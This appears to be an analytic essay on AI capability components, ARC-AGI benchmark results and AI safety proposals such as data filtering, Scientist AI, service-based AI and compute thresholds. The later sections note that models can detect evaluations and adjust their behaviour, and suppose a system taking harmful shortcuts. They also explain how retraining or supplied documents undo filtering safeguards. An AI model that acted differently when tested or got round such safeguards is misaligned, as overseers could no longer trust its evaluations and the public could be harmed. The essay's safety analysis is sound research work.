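ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, looked like a good test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to produce the matching grid for a new one. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none needs language or specialised knowledge. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, though Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person scored about 60 per cent. The table combines their figures with those of ARC Prize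 and its leaderboard.

| Date | System | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best AI system | 3.0 | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement harness | 54 | $30 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6 | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | – |

Chollet and colleagues credit reasoning models with a nonzero amount of fluid intelligence, but they also found signs that the models had prior exposure to the benchmark. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions don't mention colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the benchmark's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data contained a good deal of ARC material, and that a model can overfit even to hidden puzzles if they resemble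 the public ones closely enough. They can't tell how much this raised the scores, or whether any developer intended it.

Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the progress to spending on compute. This is partly right, since Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on one puzzle from the earlier ARC-AGI-1 that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96. But spending more on each puzzle can't be the whole explanation, because the best score rose from 54 to 84.6 per cent while the cost per task more than halved. Prices are also an imperfect measure of compute, because they depend on chips and profit margins and leave out some training costs.

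The refinement harness also made Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them against the example grids and try again. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that this raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent, at 38 times the cost. The same checking would be impossible on a task without examples.

At the other extreme, CompressARC is a network with 76,000 parameters that learns each puzzle from scratch, with no prior training. It solved at least 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Some of these puzzles can therefore be solved without stored knowledge, though 4 per cent is far below 92.5.

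A test in a new format, such as ARC-AGI-3, should separate knowledge of the test from more general ability. At first the results supported the sceptics. ARC Prize tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both scored below 1 per cent. They often mistook an unfamiliar game for one from their training data. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on the new games. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower on ARC-AGI-2, at 90.4 per cent, but reached 30.2 per cent on the games. By September, Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the games in the same harness.

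ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI to work out a new game. But with its reasoning retained, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. Developers may have trained on similar games by then. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and it does not regard Astra as AGI.

The record is therefore evidence against treating the lack of fluid intelligence as a lasting ceiling. It doesn't establish what produced the gains, because reasoning, familiarity with the format, compute and harnesses all changed over the same 14 months, and no experiment varied them one at a time.

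### Research that speeds up research

The enhancement loop can also be tested, because AI systems now do some AI research. The METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up a small model's training showed how quickly returns to effort fell in one run. It doesn't measure k, because the agents' improvements never made the agents themselves more capable.

An AI developer's overall pace is closer to what matters. Anthropic, which uses its models heavily in its own research, has found no sustained doubling of its pace. So far, this rules out the most dramatic version of the loop, but not a smaller effect. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of a research team's time, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding now takes 4 per cent of the original time and everything else still takes 60 per cent, so the team works about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even instant coding would raise this only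 to about 1.7. The team's pace can't double until AI also speeds up some of the other work, such as choosing experiments or running them.

This bottleneck argument holds as long as the other work stays the same. But the team might use its easily produced code to replace some of that work, for example by running many small experiments instead of thinking carefully about one. How much that would help again depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other.

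### Finding where to intervene

A list of components can suggest where to look. The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 show both the value and the limits of such a list. ARC Prize analyzed the game records and described what looked like failures of reasoning. The models noticed the effect of an action but didn't turn it into a general rule, or they finished a level without learning how the game worked. OpenAI's engineers started from that analysis, looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and suspected a memory problem, because the harness was deleting the model's reasoning after every move.

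Both diagnoses were sensible readings of the same kind of evidence, and both fit the list. Restoring memory added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, which brought the model within ten points of OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. An engineer who had considered "memory" or "integration" as a possible cause would have known what to try, but only a test could show whether it would add 2 points or 25. Nor could the engineer have predicted from the list that Astra, a few weeks later, would do far better than Sol without those settings.

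## What a decomposition says about which gains are safe

The bottleneck argument has a hopeful counterpart in AI safety. If a missing component can keep a system from doing something useful, it might also keep the system from doing something terrible, and a developer could leave that component out on purpose.

1. Serious harm requires a particular component or combination of components.
2. A developer can build a system without it.
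3. Nothing else in the system can do the same work, and nobody can add the component later.
4. So the developer can safely raise everything else.

The third premise is easy to forget, and most of the argument's problems come from it. Five proposals rely on some version of the argument: withholding knowledge, withholding goals, adding only compute and organisation, limiting compute, and amplifying people instead of machines.

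### Withholding knowledge

A model that never learned a dangerous technique cannot reveal it to someone who asks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. They first checked documents against a list of keywords, and about 92 per cent contained too few of the terms to need further review. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest. The milder version restored the documents from the final stage of training that a small classifier labelled harmless. Every model trained on the same amount of text, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute.

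The usual test for the missing knowledge gives four possible answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scores 46. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test that scored each possible answer separately. There the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. This result is cleaner than that of the damage experiment on OLMo-2, which weakened arithmetic along with recall. But the models were small, and short questions might not reveal a subtle loss that would matter in longer work.

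Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Developers often train a finished model to suppress hazardous answers, but several hundred steps of further training usually undo this. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, over ten times as many as the other safeguards in the comparison.

The third premise fails here because the filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the input. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look the information up has less need of the model, and that a company running its own model could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a restricted library.

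Someone can also restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models got about 36 per cent of this improvement on viral proteins (uncertainty range 13 to 60) and 99 per cent on other proteins, so filtering was selective and had a greater effect as the models grew. Yet further training on the removed material restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also be cheap for someone with suitable data and skills. Filtering is more durable than the alternatives,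 but none of them is very durable.

To remove knowledge more precisely, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They targeted medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In medicine, their largest filtered models performed as if they had trained with 7,000 times less compute. Stating the loss in compute is useful because missing knowledge otherwise has no unit. Filtering depends on finding the relevant text, however, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling at scale as the critical difficulty. Developers can instead steer hazardous knowledge into chosen parameters during training and then delete those parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites work in which this approach still worked when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

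The third premise is also in tension with the conclusion. On Newell's account, a system knows whatever it could derive from what it has, so a model that reasons better can recover more of what the filter removed. Filtering should work best on facts that nobody could infer from the remaining text, such as the results of particular experiments, and worst on conclusions that follow from ordinary textbooks. A developer who withholds knowledge and then improves reasoning "freely" weakens the safeguard, and neither experiment measured by how much.

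### Withholding goals

A system might know everything and still be safe if it has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning. A completely paralysed person, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that builds theories to explain its data and answers questions with probabilities, but doesn't pursue goals. Researchers could use it to generate hypotheses, or to estimate the risk of an action proposed by another AI system and block the action if the risk is too high. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the plan as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing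 intelligence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system in two steps. The first is to rewrite the data to distinguish claims from facts. If a blogger writes that a bridge is safe, the dataset records that the blogger wrote it, and the model has to estimate for itself whether the bridge is safe. This is meant to stop the model from imitating human writers, including their drives and lies. The second step is to ensure that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecaster paid for accuracy might predict a bank run to cause one, but a model trained on a fixed dataset isn't rewarded for causing what it predicts.

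Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards it for doing so. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem's value depends on them. The paper also lists requirements for rewriting the data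 but gives no algorithm that meets them.

The third premise fails even for a perfect predictor, because goals are easy to add. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, doing it and reporting the result. The informal critique *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that an accurate answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to cure it. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or agents that use the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) sensibly concludes that the predictor is one part of a larger system, and that developers still need assurance about the whole.

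A system that never acts can still learn about cause and effect from the many experiments people have already run and written up. A commenter notes that simple assumptions, such as that causes generally come before their effects, also help. So the same critique's objection that such a system can't learn what causes what, because correlations alone don't settle it, is too strong. But a system that could run its own experiments would probably learn faster, so a developer who doesn't let its system act may fall behind one who does.

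Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, withholds goals from AI in another way. He separates learning from competence, much as Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In his model, AI development produces a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service could translate better than any human without having plans beyond the text. Together, the services could then be superhuman at nearly everything without a single agent running them.

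Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can translate, program and plan, so the boundaries between services now lie mostly in instructions and surrounding software. This matters for safety because those are easier to change than a network that can do only one thing. Drexler lists bad actors using the services, and people using them to build dangerous agents, among the risks. Some customers will want an agent, because bounded services won't satisfy someone who wants a system to make money by whatever means and with little supervision.

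### Many copies of something trustworthy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's capability amplification starts with a person or model that people already trust with small questions and lets it pass sub-questions to copies of itself. This adds no new knowledge or goals. Suppose each copy works for 15 minutes and can ask five sub-questions, and the questions go three levels deep. The first copy then has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 helpers, and together they do 39 hours of work. A developer can train a new model to give the group's answers directly, then repeat the process with copies of that model. In terms of the informal list, each round raises compute and integration.

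The hope is that if people can trust each step, they can trust the whole system. If people would endorse every step, a bad outcome could come only from a chain of steps that each looked acceptable. This doesn't guarantee safety, but it is a better starting point than training a system only to get results.

The method assumes that hard tasks divide into small ones, an assumption that a project called factored cognition began examining in 2018. Multiplication, adding up lists and rough numerical estimates all divided well. In principle, people answering small questions can carry out any algorithm, so when the method fails, it is because people working in short pieces didn't find the right one. The hardest case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, because a helper with 15 minutes has none of the concepts that a student reaching that page has spent weeks building up. The project's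 early results were worked examples, which show that some tasks divide but not what share of useful work does.

Errors add up too. If each of the 156 copies answers correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, the group succeeds only about 21 per cent of the time. Some copies can check others, but they must then recognise mistakes in work they see only part of. Trustworthy copies may also form an untrustworthy group, because each sees so little of the task. For example, a kind and careful translator who is given one sentence of a blackmail letter will probably translate it.

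### Counting operations

All these proposals require someone to judge a system's knowledge, its goals or what it can divide into parts, whereas measuring training compute only requires counting operations. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

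Regulators had good reasons to choose an input they could measure. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, when there is no model to test yet. A small company can also see at once that the rule doesn't apply to it.

The objections to a fixed compute threshold arise because compute is a weak proxy for capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites gains in algorithmic efficiency of 3 to 6 times a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model now at the threshold with between a ninth and a thirty-sixth of the compute in two years. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so models just above the threshold fall further behind the best ones. Over time, the threshold therefore misses some models that matter and covers some that don't. The compute count also leaves out the harness and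 most inference compute.

Small specialised models are another gap. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took roughly 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The rule wouldn't apply to it anyway, because it isn't general-purpose, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that misuse of such models could pose substantial risks.

These objections are much stronger against a ceiling on compute than against the Act, which uses the compute count to decide which models to examine more closely. A ceiling would be safe only if nobody could do serious harm with less compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for such harm every year. Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or move the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. The count can therefore be wrong fairly often and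 still work as a first filter, provided someone corrects the errors later.

### Amplifying people

Existing human minds may be the safest ones to amplify. Nobody knows how to write down human values for a machine, but a person who becomes more intelligent presumably keeps most of the values they had before. One of Bostrom's ways to give a powerful mind acceptable motives is to start with a mind that already has them and enhance it. People are also slow to amplify and can't copy themselves, so an unpleasant surprise would unfold over years, and everyone else would have time to respond.

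Critics doubt that human values are good enough to make amplified people safe. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that an AI agent with superhuman capabilities would be seriously dangerous even if its moral flaws were only those of an ordinary human. They were writing about machines that imitate people, but the same concern applies to amplified people. They also observe that large imbalances of power between groups of people have usually gone badly for the weaker side. A small amplified elite would create such an imbalance. We tolerate ordinary ambition partly because people of similar ability can resist it.

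The claim that people keep their values when their intelligence is amplified also assumes that intelligence and character are separable in the brain, so that a treatment can change one without the other. A drug that improved concentration might also make someone less cautious or less sympathetic. Gentler methods such as better tools and teaching carry less of this risk, but their likely gains are smaller. Amplifying people is also slow, which makes it safer but delays the benefits. Children born with improved genes this year would begin their research careers in the 2040s, which would be too late to help if dangerous machines arrived first.

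### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

These proposals share a difficulty, which is that safe components can be used to build something unsafe. Suppose a bank vault opens only when two people turn their keys together. A thief with only one key can steal nothing, so testing each key separately would reveal no danger.

The hopeful argument depends on this kind of interaction, because withholding a component prevents harm only if the other components are harmless without it. But then anyone who supplies the missing component gets all of the danger at once, and the danger is greater the more the developer has improved the other components. For example, someone could give a filtered model a hazardous document, or put a predictor inside a loop that carries out its advice. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the safeguards they tried, alone or together, withstood someone who both retrained the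 model and supplied the missing information.

A system made of many similar agents raises the same problem. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Testing one agent can't rule out capabilities that thousands could have together. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues stated their guarantee for a single predictor and left open for future work whether it holds when several interact.

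Developers can still reason about safety from components if they control how the components are combined. A company that runs its own model decides which tools the model can use and can watch what it does with them, so the third premise may hold well enough in practice. But once the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can choose which other components to combine with it.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

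A locksmith and a burglar may have identical skills but differ in disposition, the tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. No list of capabilities includes disposition. Knowledge, reasoning, compute and integration describe how well a system could do something, not whether it will do it or tell anyone afterwards. Two models could get the same scores on all ten abilities in the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues even if only one of them admits its mistakes.

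Adding "good character" as a fifth item would not repair the list, because knowledge is a quantity, while the same disposition can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Obedience, for example, is a virtue in an assistant until someone tells it to do harm. Dispositions are also harder to test. A model that solves a problem without having seen the answer can solve that problem, but good behaviour in a test shows only how the model behaves in tests. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

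A gain in capability can make an unchanged disposition much more dangerous. Suppose a system takes a harmful shortcut once in every 10,000 tasks. At 100 tasks a day, this happens about three or four times a year, and its owners can deal with each case. At a million tasks a day, it happens 100 times a day. Only compute has increased, which seems the most neutral of the four components. Better reasoning can also increase the harm if the system takes shortcuts just as often but finds more consequential ones.

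We can't use the informal list of knowledge, reasoning, compute and integration to divide gains into safe and unsafe ones, because whether an increase in reasoning is safe depends on what the system tends to do with it, who controls the system, and the levels of the other components.

### Thresholds on end tasks

AI companies that set danger thresholds for their own models generally don't set them on components such as knowledge or reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues quote three examples from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the following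 months could reach its threshold for helping novices cause harm.

Each threshold applies to a result, whether the model reaches it by remembering more, reasoning better or using a search engine. The developer therefore doesn't have to assume that any component is irreplaceable. A limit on stored knowledge would require that assumption, because a model could stay under the limit by looking everything up.

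The disadvantage is that nobody can responsibly test the end task by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so evaluators use substitutes, many of which still measure components. The multiple-choice benchmark in *Deep Ignorance* tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues state that it doesn't directly measure the ability to cause biological harm, which may also require using tools and interpreting images. A high score is a reason for concern, but a low score from a model without tools is weak evidence of what the same model could do with them.

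An informal list of components helps an evaluator decide what to vary in a test. The evaluator can give the model reference documents, let it think for longer, connect it to better software, or let several copies work together. If the model stays below the threshold under all these conditions, the developer has much better evidence than a low score on any one component would provide. That evidence covers only the combinations tested, so a developer who later adds a tool or a longer memory has to test again.
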